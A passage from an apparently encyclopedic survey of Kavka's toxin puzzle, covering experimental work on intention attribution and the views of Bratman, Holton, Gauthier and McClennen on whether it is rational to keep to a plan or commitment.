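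Unlike Ted, an ordinary person can't expect to drink tomorrow simply because she has decided to. The difference must be that she will have an excellent reason to revoke the decision, so she expects to give up the intention before it can lead her to drink. But that is an expectation about what she will do, and it seems to be what convinces her that she will lack a motive. Rudy-Hiller's claim that the belief about motives is more basic than the belief about trying is therefore doubtful. The two beliefs may depend on each other.

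### Experiments on ordinary judgments

Philosophers who say that you cannot form the intention rely partly on their own sense of what counts as an intention. In *Toxic intentions*, Buckwalter and Turri (2024) tested the ordinary concept with three experiments based on the puzzle. Participants denied that the protagonist had a good reason to do something such as drink a toxic chemical, but still judged that he voluntarily intended to do it. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that the ordinary concept of intention does not require a reason for the act, and that people regard intentions as just as voluntary as decisions.

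These attributions relied on the protagonist's professed choice. But you can also say before midnight that you will drink the toxin, and the scanner may detect no intention to do so. An experiment in which participants take a character at his word can't easily test whether someone who professes a choice has the matching intention.

In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2021) tested whether people attribute an intention to someone who believes success is impossible. They gave each of 540 American adults one of five short stories, about a captured soldier, a lifeguard, a heroin addict, a physicist or a man with a broken-down car. In one version the character believed that success was impossible and said, for instance, "It's impossible but I will withstand the torture", while in the other the character believed it was possible. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that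 the character intended to succeed was 5.25 in the impossible version and 6.32 in the possible one.

In two further experiments, with 290 and 140 participants after exclusions, Buckwalter and colleagues used only the story of the physicist, Sabrina, who says that she will solve a certain proof. Participants had to choose between two answers about her intention. These are the percentages who said that she had it:

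| Answers offered | Sabrina believes the proof is impossible | Sabrina believes it is possible |
|---|---:|---:|
| She does or does not intend to solve it | 94% | 100% |
| She actually intends to, or is only telling herself that she does | 46% | 92% |
| The same answers, after she cancels all her other work for the project | 82% | 96% |

The drop to 46% suggests that many people doubted Sabrina's intention once the questionnaire offered them a way to say so. Buckwalter and colleagues think participants were being charitable, and would not attribute an irrational intention to her without stronger evidence. The rise to 82% when she cancels her other work fits this explanation, but participants may also have taken the cancellation as a sign that she doesn't really think the proof is impossible. The researchers acknowledge that participants may not fully accept such a stipulation about her beliefs.

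The wording of the questions also affected the answers in a related study. Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Without Intending*, used a story about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will increase emissions. When 106 people could tick every description that applied, 61 said he had decided to increase emissions and only 14 said he had intended to. But when another 104 people had to pick the better description, most said only that he knew about the damage, and few said he had decided on it or intended it.

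If we take the results about Sabrina at face value, they count against the exclusion thesis as a limit on what people will call an intention. They are less damaging to the entailment thesis than they seem, because Sabrina also says that she *will* solve the proof, so participants may have thought she held both beliefs. They do not count against Mele's constraint. The soldier, the lifeguard and the others expect to fail, but none of them expects not to try, whereas in the toxin puzzle you expect that you won't even try to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon.

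## The planning theory of intention and when a plan should be kept

So far the difficulty has been how to become settled, at midnight, on drinking the toxin. Another approach to winning the million starts with whether it could be rational to keep to that plan afterwards. People often carry out plans they would drop if they reconsidered them, and sometimes this is sensible. If drinking the toxin were sensible in the same way, step 3 of the argument would be false, and you could form the intention without expecting to act irrationally. Michael Bratman's planning theory is largely about when it is rational to keep a plan, and he thinks it would not be rational to keep the plan to drink the toxin.

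### Partial plans

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), points out that the plans we make to save time and to coordinate are usually partial. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not yet decided how to get to the airport. His spouse can already plan to meet him, and he can decide the rest later.

Partial plans must be consistent with each other and with what you believe. They must also have means-end coherence, which means that you fill in each step by the time you believe it needs to be settled. If Bratman is about to leave his hotel on Sunday and still has no plan for getting to the airport, his plans lack means-end coherence, even though they don't contradict each other.

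Both requirements shape his reasoning about the journey. Because he intends to fly, he has to find a way to the airport. He has arranged to meet an old friend at the time of the afternoon limousine, so consistency rules out the limousine before he weighs it against other options. He can still take a cab or a bus after seeing his friend, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

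The intention to fly determines which options the traveller has to weigh, and is not itself weighed against speed and cost. Bratman calls this kind of reason a framework reason, and he thinks its force depends on how well the whole practice of planning serves what we rationally want. So he would not treat your decision to drink the toxin as an extra consideration in favour of drinking it. He suspects that if intentions had such force by their nature, we could create reasons from nothing.

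### Keeping a plan without thinking again

Plans would be of little use if we kept reopening them. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given what you now believe, which suggests that you have no reason to stick to it once your beliefs change. Bratman thinks the comparison neglects the trouble of reconsidering an intention, that is, of reopening the question of whether to do what you already intend to do. By the time you act, you have usually built other plans around the first one, and if you reconsider it, you may have to rethink those too.

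Suppose you have chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and at the box office you find that the tickets cost more than you expected but are still affordable. If you reconsidered, you might decide that the concert was now slightly better. But you would have to find out whether it had seats left, how to get there and whether your friends would come, and you might miss the start of both. Changing your plan would be an improvement, but too small to justify the trouble of reconsidering.

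You often can't tell whether reconsidering is worthwhile without doing most of the thinking you hoped to avoid. Bratman therefore looks at habits as well as single decisions. Suppose you get surprises like the ticket price twenty times a year, and reconsidering takes effort worth $5 to you each time. Twice you would find a change of plan worth $30, and the other eighteen times you would find nothing better. If you reconsidered every time, you would gain $60 but use $100 worth of effort. You would be $40 better off with a habit of carrying on, even though you would miss two good changes.

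On Bratman's account, it can be rational to carry on even on those two occasions:

1. It was reasonable to form the intention.
2. Your habit of not reconsidering in such circumstances is reasonable, because it serves you well enough in the long run.
3. If that habit leads you not to reconsider, it is reasonable of you not to reconsider.
4. So it is reasonable to keep the intention, and reasonable to act on it.

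This approach has two tiers: the consequences justify the habit, and the habit justifies what you do on a particular occasion. The consequences include effects on coordination. A friend who knows you rarely cancel a lunch date will make more effort to keep one with you. You can also make sacrifices more confidently in the early stages of writing a book if you know you won't treat every difficulty as an excuse to abandon it.

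### Why the habit does not cover the toxin

Bratman holds that people should normally not reconsider a plan unless something relevant has changed, which looks promising for anyone who wants the million. Nothing unexpected need happen between midnight and the afternoon, because you knew all along that you would have no reason to drink once the money was in the bank. So if you could somehow acquire the intention, and a good habit then kept you from reconsidering it, it might seem reasonable to drink.

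Bratman's answer draws on an objection to rule utilitarianism, the view that we should judge acts by rules and rules by their consequences. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has good consequences overall, but breaking a promise you made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good than keeping it. If you accept the rule only for its consequences and know that breaking it would be better here, it is hard to see why you should obey it. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called such obedience "superstitious rule-worship".

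Bratman restricts the two-tier approach to avoid a similar worship of habits. If it is obvious to you that dropping the plan would be better, even after the costs of thinking again, you must reconsider unless you have a special reason to distrust your judgment. Outside the theatre, it is not obvious that dropping the plan would be better. But with the vial in front of you, you can see in a moment that you could pour the toxin away, keep the million and stay well. You also have no other plans that depend on drinking it.

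At midnight you considered whether the intention was worth having. If you had thought separately about whether to drink the toxin, you would have decided not to. So your deliberation at midnight doesn't show that you have nothing to gain by reconsidering before you drink.

Under the linking principle, you cannot rationally form the intention, because you can foresee that you should reopen the question and refuse. Bratman's exact wording, quoted in Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009), covers only people who expect to have rational control over whether they perform the act. Mele's Ted has no such control, so on this wording he can win the prize without violating the principle.

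### Ann's second beer

Good habits help when you do not reconsider, but people facing temptation often do reconsider and find that they now prefer to give in. Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* compares the toxin puzzle with a case of this kind, which Alberts sets out in detail. Ann likes beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but after more than one beer she can't concentrate on reading. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book to more beer and no book. Once she has drunk the first beer, she prefers a second to the book. She knows in advance that her preference will change in this way and that it will change back after dinner.

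Bratman first considers sophisticated choice, which he calls sophistication. A sophisticated chooser adopts only plans whose later steps she expects to favour when she reaches them, judged afresh at that point. She accepts the linking principle together with what Bratman calls the standard view, that the rationality of an act depends on how you rank your options when you act. Before dinner, Ann would then reason as follows:

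1. After one beer, I will prefer a second beer to the book.
2. So it will be rational to have the second beer and irrational to refuse it.
3. So I cannot now rationally intend to stop at one.

Bratman thinks this is the wrong result, because a rational person can decide to have one beer and stick to her decision. But the same reasoning gives the result he wants in the toxin case. At midnight a sophisticated chooser expects to prefer not to drink the toxin later, so she does not form the intention to drink it.

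Resolute choice, which Bratman calls resolution, gives the opposite verdicts. A resolute chooser adopts the best available plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, as long as she learns nothing unexpected and her basic values don't change. She also accepts the linking principle, but rejects the standard view. Ann would therefore stop at one beer, as Bratman thinks she should. But a resolute chooser would also drink the toxin after the money had arrived. Bratman objects that this does not take proper account of the fact that we act at particular times and can affect only what comes later.

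His own proposal, the no-regret condition, takes account of how you would look back on your choice at the end of the plan. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, explains plan's end as the point beyond which your attitude towards the act will not change. The condition has two parts:

1. If you kept to the plan, you would be glad about it at plan's end.
2. If you abandoned the plan, you would regret it at plan's end.

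If both are true, then other things being equal you should keep to the plan, even though you now prefer to abandon it. The two cases then compare like this:

| | Ann's second beer | The toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan in advance | Have one beer, then read | Intend to drink, then drink |
| Preference when the time comes | A second beer | Not to drink |
| Unexpected information | None | None |
| Sophisticated choice | She cannot plan to stop at one beer | You cannot plan to drink |
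| Resolute choice | She stops at one beer | You drink |
| Plan's end, if you kept to the plan | She is glad that she could read | You regret making yourself ill for nothing |
| Plan's end, if you abandoned the plan | She regrets the second beer | You are glad that you stayed well |
| Verdict of the no-regret condition | Keep to the plan | Abandon the plan |

Ann's preference for a second beer is temporary, and after dinner she again favors her original plan. In the toxin case, once you have the money, you will not come to think that you should have drunk the toxin.

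Under this condition, then, Ann can rationally form her intention but you cannot rationally form yours. Alberts instead takes Bratman to advise forming the intention for the money and then abandoning it, and objects that nobody can intend what she knows she will not do. But the linking principle rules out this combination, and Hinchman and the philosopher Carl Ginet take Bratman to deny that you can rationally form the intention.

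A resolute chooser could dispute the claim that you would regret drinking, since you might look back on the whole episode and be delighted to be $990,000 better off. Bratman's argument requires you to look back on the drinking separately, as something you did when you already had the money. Gauthier and McClennen would assess the whole plan, so the prospect of regretting the drinking alone need not change their minds.

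### Objections to the no-regret condition

Holton tests the condition with the example of Yuri, who is in love with both Tonia and Lara. When he is with either woman, he is convinced that she is the one for him and vows to stay with her, but he keeps seeing both. All three are losing trust in his promises. It would clearly be rational for him to commit to one of the women and stay with her. But if he is contented by nature, he will not regret his choice whoever he ends up with, so he fails the second part of the condition. If he is discontented by nature, he will regret either choice, so he fails the first part. If he keeps wavering between regret and contentment, he will not stably meet either part.

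One could reply that the condition is only one way of showing that you should keep a plan, so Yuri may have other reasons to keep his. But then failing the condition would not by itself show that you should not drink the toxin. Bratman would also have to assume that you should follow your present preference unless the condition is met. That assumption counts against Yuri keeping his promise to Tonia when he is with Lara.

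Hinchman objects that it is too demanding to require people to expect not to regret an act, because they know that any act can have unforeseen consequences. The problem is clearest when success is unlikely. Suppose you have planned a week of preparation for an audition that you have a 10% chance of passing, and the part would make your career. Halfway through, you feel like stopping. You will probably fail and wish you had the week back, but it may still be rational to carry on. Hinchman concludes that the relevant regret is about whether it was rational to act as you did, given what you expected at the time. If you failed the audition, you could regret the lost week without regretting your decision in that sense.

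In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), Hinchman revises the no-regret condition so that it concerns trust in yourself. Besides the self who forms an intention and the self who acts on it, he describes a "twice-future" self who looks back on how the other two were related. After dinner, for example, Ann can judge whether she was right at the table to trust the earlier self who had planned her evening. In his later paper, Hinchman compares forming an intention to telling a story in which your acting self is a character and your twice-future self is the audience. He broadly agrees with Bratman's approach, but thinks Bratman needs to explain why future regret should matter to you when you form an intention.

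Bratman later gives a reason for keeping plans that does not depend on regret. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he claims that you govern yourself over time only if you also govern yourself at each relevant moment. Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the sirens. He manages his future behaviour this way, but he does not govern himself while the ropes hold him.

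Self-governance over time also requires the right connections between your choices. Bratman takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and finds the two values impossible to compare. If he decides to stay and then decides to fight, each choice may express something he values, but he has broken the connections that hold a planned course of action together. He would govern himself more fully over time by keeping his first decision. Bratman compares one person acting at different times to different people acting together.

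This helps to explain why Yuri should stop going back and forth, whatever he would regret. His case is not exactly like that of Sartre's young man, who never thinks that one choice is clearly better, whereas Yuri always does. But the idea does little to justify drinking the toxin. If you drank it, your choices would be connected over time, but you would be acting against everything you valued about your options that afternoon. Unless you had some further reason to drink, you would not be governing yourself at that moment, and so you would not be doing so over time.

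### Holton's resolutions

Bratman's no-regret condition requires Ann to think about her future regret while she already wants the second beer. Richard Holton puts more weight on her not reconsidering at all. In *Rational Resolve* (2004), he draws on evidence that temptation changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, and not always irrationally. After the first beer, Ann might start to believe that a second would do her more good than an evening with the book. If she then refuses it, she seems to be acting against her judgment. Holton answers that she would judge the second beer to be better if she reconsidered, but that her judgment doesn't change if she doesn't reconsider.

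Ann can avoid reconsidering her plan to stop at one beer by forming what Holton calls a resolution, which is an intention to do something combined with a second intention not to let temptation deflect the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can defeat the second intention as easily as the first. If Ann's wish for another beer can make her give up the plan to stop at one, it may also make her give up the plan not to reconsider. Bales and Handfield (2021) raise the further puzzle that what seems rational for a tempted person given his beliefs and desires can seem irrational given his resolution.

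Holton's defence of resolutions does not license every kind of persistence. In his view, it is irrational to reconsider, conclude that you should change your mind and then carry on anyway. But it can be rational not to reconsider in the first place, even if you would have changed your mind. He therefore distinguishes two versions of the linking principle in his next *Strength of Will* lecture (2009):

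- **Strong version:** you should not form an intention if you believe that you should rationally revise it if you were to reconsider.
- **Weak version:** you should not form an intention if you believe that, when the time comes, you should rationally reconsider and revise it.

Holton rejects the strong version with an example from a naval battle. Your instruments show that someone is attacking your ship from within a 30-degree arc to the north-east. If you waited, you could calculate the attacker's exact position and fire a single missile. But you expect more attacks and need to attend to those, so you decide to fire a barrage across the whole arc at the best moment. If you reconsidered when that moment came, you would revise the plan, but it is reasonable to form it and not reconsider. In a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet finds Holton's case against the strong version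 convincing and adds that this version would make even ordinary resolutions against temptation irrational.

The weak version leaves open whether you can rationally intend to drink the toxin, since that depends on whether you should reconsider in the afternoon. According to Ginet, two of the habits that Holton thinks reasonable give different answers. It is reasonable to reconsider a resolution when your reason for making it no longer applies, and your reason was the million, which you now have. But it is also reasonable not to reconsider because of a temptation you expected when you resolved, and you expected to want to refuse. Ginet finds Holton's verdict mixed. Some of Holton's remarks suggest that offers like the billionaire's are too rare for a habit of not reconsidering in such cases to be worth having. If so, Holton can agree with Bratman that you should reconsider.

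This answer depends on how common such offers are. Holton asks how we would bring up children in a world with many toxin cases. We already teach children not to reconsider what to do once they have made a promise or knowingly led someone to rely on them. Perhaps parents in that world would teach their children to treat intentions to drink toxins the same way. Holton grants that we may be unable to form the intention, but he doesn't think this shows that forming it would be irrational.

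Ginet distinguishes the cases by whether you expect that changing your mind would be a mistake. Before dinner, Ann thinks it would be a mistake to change her mind at the table, so she can rationally hope that she won't reconsider. At midnight, you think you would be right to change your mind about the toxin, so you cannot rationally hope that you won't. This is a better explanation than rarity, but it doesn't fit easily with Ginet's own observation that, at midnight, you should apparently hope you have a tendency not to reconsider, because without one you probably can't form the resolution. You would want the tendency for the sake of the million, but not its effect in the afternoon.

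### Whether planning theory could accept resolute choice

McClennen thinks that Bratman's own theory supports drinking the toxin. In his 1990 version of the puzzle, the scanner also checks whether you will be able to carry out your intention without abandoning it. Tonight it is in your interest to be someone who will drink, but tomorrow it will be in your interest not to. McClennen treats this as a coordination problem between your present and future selves, which a policy of not reconsidering would solve. He asks why Bratman, who already values stable plans because they aid coordination, should not accept this policy too.

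Bratman agrees that coordination has benefits beyond saving time and thought. But he replies that McClennen needs an unrestricted two-tier approach, on which you should follow a useful policy even when you would obviously do better now to abandon it. Bratman rejects this approach for people who want to justify both their policies and their individual acts. He conjectures that the approach may suit the designers of an artificial planner, who can build in whichever strategies of reconsideration work best.

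Laura DeHelian and McClennen answered in 1993 that this was not McClennen's position. They defended an alternative that, like Bratman's restricted approach, reduces the problem of rule-worship, and they argued that Bratman could adopt it without giving up his central analysis of plans and intentions. They also saw no need for different standards for human and artificial intelligence. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* describes the kind of plan McClennen means as one you can defend both when you make it and when you have to act on it.

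On Bratman's reading too, McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to a policy only if her earlier and later selves can both reasonably expect to benefit from it. Drinking the toxin seems to meet this condition, because your afternoon self has the million as well as the illness. But suppose the billionaire offered a banquet at midnight instead of money. By the afternoon you would have only the memory of the banquet to weigh against a day of illness, and it would be much harder to argue that drinking benefits your later self.

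DeHelian and McClennen seem right about much of Bratman's theory. Someone who intends to drink the toxin, expects to drink it and prepares the glass can have consistent and coherent plans. But Bratman's restriction on the two-tier approach is a greater obstacle to their defense of drinking. By the afternoon, it is obvious that you can have $1,000,000 by refusing or $990,000 by drinking, and the restriction requires you to reconsider. To defend drinking, they have to compare the $990,000 with the $0 you would have had without the policy, although $0 is no longer one of your options.

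The appeal to coordination does not settle which comparison you should make. If you don't turn up for lunch, your friend can respond by refusing to make plans with you again. But in his 2017 essay, Bratman objects to McClennen's idea of a bargain between your selves at different times, because the earlier self will no longer be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

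## The view that drinking is rational because adopting the plan was

David Gauthier thinks you should compare $990,000 with $0, even after the money has arrived. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) starts from a problem about two farmers. As in the toxin puzzle, a commitment brings a benefit before you have to act on it, but here the benefit comes from a neighbour's help.

### Two harvests

Gauthier adapts the story from David Hume. Your crops will be ready next week, and your neighbour's a week after that. You would both do better harvesting together than alone, and she will help you next week if she expects you to help her in return. But once she has helped you, helping her would take work and gain you nothing. You are indifferent to her, and because you are selling the farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, her help next year and your reputation in the district no longer matter to you.

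Suppose you and another farmer can help each other with the harvest. Help is worth $5,000 to whoever gets it and costs $2,000 to whoever gives it. If you help each other, you each gain $3,000. If you take her help and don't return it, you gain $5,000 and she loses $2,000.

Your neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and you are a poor liar, so you have to give her a sincere assurance. Gauthier means something firmer than merely saying what you intend, but without the moral weight of a promise, because he wants to discuss rationality alone. The difficulty is then:

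1. Your neighbour will help you only if you sincerely assure her that you will help her in return.
2. You cannot sincerely assure her of this if you know that you will have sufficient reason not to help her, and that you will act on your reasons.
3. If your reasons depend only on how your life will go from the moment you act, you will have sufficient reason not to help her.
4. So you cannot give the assurance, and you both harvest alone.

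Each of you misses out on $3,000. Gauthier accepts the first two steps and rejects the account of reasons in the third. He argues that if you want your life to go as well as possible, you should not always choose the act with the best consequences from then on, because always deliberating that way will make your life go worse.

One reply is that a rational person in your position can do no better than harvest alone. Someone who was fond of her neighbour, or a better liar, would do better, but that is no more troubling than a stronger person being able to harvest faster. Gauthier answers that being rational doesn't limit what you can do as physical weakness does. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her based on her reasons, and returning the help is one of the acts open to you. It would be surprising if acting successfully on your reasons left you worse off by the standard those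 reasons come from.

Another reply is that the weight of a reason may change. Perhaps the strongest reason when you speak to your neighbour is that returning her help belongs to the best course of action you can choose, but a fortnight later it is the work you could avoid. You would know about this change when you gave the assurance, so you would expect to refuse and would not be sincere. Gauthier concludes that the first reason must still outweigh the second when you have to do the work.

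### Judging ways of deliberating

Gauthier defends this conclusion by assessing ways of deliberating before he assesses acts. Many philosophers would start with acts, judge them by their consequences, and then approve of a way of deliberating if it tends to pick the right ones. Gauthier thinks this view is appealing because of a comparison with belief. A belief is true or false however you formed it, and we judge methods of inquiry by how well they lead to true beliefs. Similarly, we could call an act successful if, when you perform it, it is part of a life that goes as well as possible for you. Good deliberation would then aim at successful acts.

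On that view, refusing to help your neighbour is the successful act, so any way of deliberating that leads you to help her is mistaken, even if the mistake benefits you. Gauthier rejects the comparison because he sees no reason to think that any standard for single acts should guide deliberation as truth guides inquiry. You care about how your life goes, and your way of deliberating affects that through more than the acts it leads you to choose. It also determines which assurances you can sincerely give, and so what other people will do for you.

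Gauthier therefore holds that a way of deliberating is rational if and only if using it makes your life go best, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. In the harvest case, always choosing the successful act earns you nothing, because your neighbour stays at home. A way of deliberating that leads you to return her help costs you $2,000 in the second week, but it lets you give an assurance that brings you $5,000 in the first.

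According to Macintosh (2022), Gauthier thinks any correct theory must fit certain principles. Two of them are that your aim determines the right style of deliberation, and that this style determines which intentions and acts are rational.

### Intentional compatibility

Gauthier still needs a test for when an earlier commitment should limit what you choose now. He calls an act intentionally compatible with your earlier acts if you could have done each of those acts intentionally while consciously intending to do this one. If you buy a ticket to Boston because you intend to fly there, staying at home is compatible with buying it, since you could have bought the ticket while intending to stay at home. But if you sincerely assure your neighbour that you will help, refusing is incompatible with that assurance, since you could not have given it sincerely while intending to refuse.

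A requirement that you always act compatibly with your past would be too strict. Suppose you sincerely promise to spend tomorrow with a friend, whatever happens, forgetting that you need the day to prepare for an important interview. If your friend would hardly mind, it is rational to break the promise.

A rule that only rational commitments should limit you can make you lose good deals. Suppose you offer $100 for a lamp that is worth $150 to you, when you should have known that the seller would take $50. Your offer was not rational, so under this rule you could refuse to pay once you had the lamp. A seller who knew that you followed the rule would not hand over the lamp, and you would lose a deal that was worth having even at $100.

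Gauthier's solution is to compare keeping the commitment with having made no commitment at all. With some later refinements left aside, you deliberate like this:

1. Check whether anything you could now choose is incompatible with your earlier acts. If nothing is, choose whatever will be best from now on.
2. Otherwise, find the best option that is compatible with your earlier acts, and work out how well your life would go if you took it.
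3. Work out how well your life would have gone if you had made neither this commitment nor any alternative to it.
4. If keeping the commitment is at least as good, choose the best compatible option. If it is worse, the commitment was foolish, and you should choose whatever is now best among all your options.

With a cost of $5,000 for turning up at the interview unprepared, the cases come out like this:

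| Commitment | If you keep it | If you had never made one | If you break it now | What you should do |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| To help with your neighbour's harvest | $3,000 | $0 | $5,000 | Keep it |
| To pay $100 for the lamp | $50 | $0 | $150 | Keep it |
| To see your friend before the interview | −$5,000 | $0 | $0 | Break it |
| To drink the toxin | $990,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | Keep it |

Bratman's restriction on useful habits requires you to consider what you would get by breaking the commitment. Under Gauthier's test, you consider this only if the commitment turns out to be foolish. The test uses the $0 you would get without the commitment only to determine whether the commitment still limits your options.

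This means that you can't consider refusing the toxin and then decide against it. Gauthier argues that including an act in your deliberations means intending to choose it if it comes out best. If you knew at midnight that you would consider refusing tomorrow, you would already have a conditional intention to refuse, and he thinks that you then couldn't form the intention to drink. To win, you must therefore expect to leave refusal out of your deliberations, much as Bratman left the afternoon limousine out of his while he still planned to meet a friend.

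The comparison with what might have been can give odd results. Suppose you learn at noon that your aunt would have given you $995,000 last night if you had made no commitment about the toxin. By this comparison, you would have been better off without the commitment, so your intention was foolish and you should pour the toxin away. Gauthier could say that you have learned that your plan was a mistake. But the news doesn't change how ill the toxin would make you or how much money you have, and you still can't get the $995,000. It is strange that it should decide whether you drink the toxin this afternoon.

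### The toxin and the couch

In Gauthier's version of the puzzle, a wealthy scholar who is shrewd about people's intentions replaces the brain scanner, and you have to drink at eight in the morning. Gauthier accepts the linking principle but thinks drinking will be rational, because it is the best act compatible with your intention and the whole course of action leaves you richer than you would otherwise have been.

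Gauthier offers a comparison to people who find this absurd. Suppose that just before midnight you could lie on a couch with your hands and feet strapped down and a tube in your mouth. A timed lock would release the toxin into the tube at eight, and another would free you later. Suppose also that the scholar would accept this as evidence that you intended to drink, and that you had no less unpleasant way of convincing him. It would surely be rational to spend the night on the couch. If you would pay $500 to avoid such a night, you would still end up with $989,500. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to make up your mind to drink, since that gets you the same million without the night on the couch.

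The objector can accept all of this and still say that being bound is different from choosing. On the couch, you make your only choice before midnight, while the money still depends on it. Without the straps, you have to choose again in the morning, when the money is already yours. The couch example supports the undisputed point that a million dollars is worth a day's illness, but it doesn't show that you would have a reason to drink if you could leave.

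Gauthier anticipates an objector who agrees that making up your mind to drink would be best, if you could do it, but says that drinking would still be irrational. He replies that on this view, a rational person has to work around her own rationality. She might pay for the straps to stop herself from acting on her reasons in the morning. Gauthier thinks it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

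The objector can agree with that too, since being that sort of person is worth a million dollars and it would be foolish to turn down the chance to become one. They disagree about whether she acts rationally when she picks up the vial. To show that she does, Gauthier needs his earlier claim that an act is rational if the way of deliberating that leads to it is rational. The couch example illustrates how much a person could lose by rejecting that claim, but it gives the claim little independent support.

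### When keeping a commitment would leave you worse off

Gauthier's test lets you keep a commitment at some loss to yourself, provided that you still end up better off than if you had never made it. The test causes problems when you would probably end up better off but might not. In another of his farming cases, the result of returning your neighbour's help depends on chance. You have an 80% chance of ending up with a score of 8 for how well your life goes, and a 20% chance of ending up with 0. If she never helps you, you will have 5.

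Giving the assurance and keeping it has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is better than 5. But if she helps you and you turn out to be unlucky, keeping the assurance would leave you with 0, and you would have had 5 if you had never given it, so you should not keep it. Since you know this in advance, the only sincere assurance you can give is that you will help her if you are lucky.

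That is not enough for your neighbour. She will have 10 if you return her help, 0 if you don't, and 9 if she never helps you. Your conditional assurance is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to her, so she would rather not help you.

The same thing could happen with the toxin. Suppose that one person in ten reacts so badly that she would pay $2 million to avoid it, while the others would pay the usual $10,000, and that a blood test the morning after the midnight deadline will show which group you are in. The expected cost of drinking is 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $209,000, so intending to drink and then drinking is worth $791,000 on average. But if the test shows that you react badly, drinking would leave you $1 million worse off than if you had never heard of the offer, and by Gauthier's test you should refuse. So the most you can intend at midnight is to drink if the result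 is good. If the billionaire pays only for an unconditional intention, you get nothing.

Gauthier had previously avoided this problem by holding that if it was rational to make a commitment given what you knew then, it was rational to keep it, even if it had turned out badly. He gave this up in 1994 because someone who follows the rule ignores what she has learned since. She carries on with a course of action she adopted to make her life go better, although she can see it is making her life go worse. He suggests that a general policy of taking such risks could make up for a loss on one occasion, an idea he applies mainly to threats.

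This is a substantial concession, because Gauthier objected that on the usual account a rational person could not make commitments that would benefit her, and his own account now has the same result, though in fewer cases. He admits this and concludes that no account of reasons can ensure that your life goes best as judged from every point in time. He can still claim that his account does better than its rival for commitments like the original toxin intention, where nothing you learn later makes the deal look worse.

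In a companion essay, *Commitment and Choice*, Gauthier calls a course of action fully confirmed if, at every stage, you can expect to do better by continuing than if you had never adopted it. Drinking the original toxin meets this standard because at midnight, at ten in the morning and in the afternoon, continuing is worth $990,000 to you, compared with $0 if you had never adopted the plan. The version with the blood test meets it only if you are lucky.

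Gauthier returned to the case in *Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle* (1998), a chapter of *Rational commitment and social justice*. This collection of essays for Kavka also contains Bratman's reply to the view. Rudy-Hiller cites Gauthier's chapter when naming him among the main dissenters, so Gauthier still rejected Kavka's verdict.

His account of cooperation changed more. In *Twenty-Five On*, published in *Ethics* in 2013, Gauthier no longer presented cooperation as a constrained way of maximising your own benefit. He argued that rational people who interact should look for an outcome that none of them could improve on without someone else losing, and each do their part to bring it about. That supports returning your neighbour's help more directly than the 1994 argument does. It is harder to see what it adds in the toxin case, where the billionaire has no stake in whether you drink and the only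 person you could be cooperating with is yourself at midnight.

Bratman's *The Interplay of Intention and Reason*, in the same issue of *Ethics*, takes its title from the last sentence of *Assure and Threaten*. Gauthier ended that essay with the ideal of a person who can stand as her own guarantor because her intentions give her reasons she can rely on later. Bratman's idea of self-governance over time is close to this ideal, but it does little to support drinking the toxin.

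### McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen reached a similar verdict on the toxin through the theory of sequential choice, which deals with decisions that you make in several steps. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he sets out principles that decision theorists tend to take for granted together, and asks which of them a rational person could do without. Put informally, they are:

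- **Simple reduction:** when a plan leaves you nothing to decide after the first step, its value depends only on its possible outcomes and their probabilities.
- **Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence:** a plan is worth the same whether you carry it out step by step or fix the whole of it with a single choice at the start.
- **Dynamic consistency:** if a plan was acceptable at the start, the rest of it is still acceptable when you get to a later step.
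- **Separability:** at each step, you should rank your remaining options exactly as you would if you had started there, with no earlier plan.

To see what separability requires, suppose a stranger wakes up tomorrow afternoon with an extra million dollars in his account and a vial of toxin on the table, having made no plans about either. He clearly should not drink the toxin. You have the same money and the same vial, so separability implies that you should not drink it either, whatever you decided at midnight.

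You would accept the whole plan if you could fix it at midnight by lying down on the couch, but if you have to carry it out yourself and you accept separability, you cannot adopt it. A sophisticated chooser therefore gives up the second principle, coincidence, since she values the plan differently depending on whether she will have to choose again. Gauthier's objector rejects the same principle when he says that being bound is different from choosing. A resolute chooser keeps coincidence and gives up separability. In the afternoon she ranks drinking above refusing because it completes the best plan available at midnight, and she would not drink if she were the stranger.

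McClennen argues for giving up separability on practical grounds. A sophisticated chooser who expects to abandon a good plan must either do without it or pay for precommitment. Suppose the billionaire let you sign a contract that would make refusing to drink ruinous, and a lawyer charged $2,000 for it. A sophisticated chooser would sign it, drink the toxin and end up with $988,000, while a resolute chooser would drink without the contract and end up with $990,000. The original rules forbid such contracts, so the sophisticated chooser gets nothing and the gap is much larger.

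By this standard, though, a third kind of chooser would do better than either. A myopic chooser adopts whatever plan looks best without asking whether she will follow it through. She could sincerely intend at midnight to drink, then change her mind in the afternoon and keep the full $1,000,000. She does so well only because she doesn't foresee her change of mind, as you would in her place. That is a good reason not to imitate her, but it also means that we can't tell from someone's winnings alone whether she chose rationally. McClennen has to say that the resolute chooser's winnings count in her favour because she gets them while correctly foreseeing what she will do.

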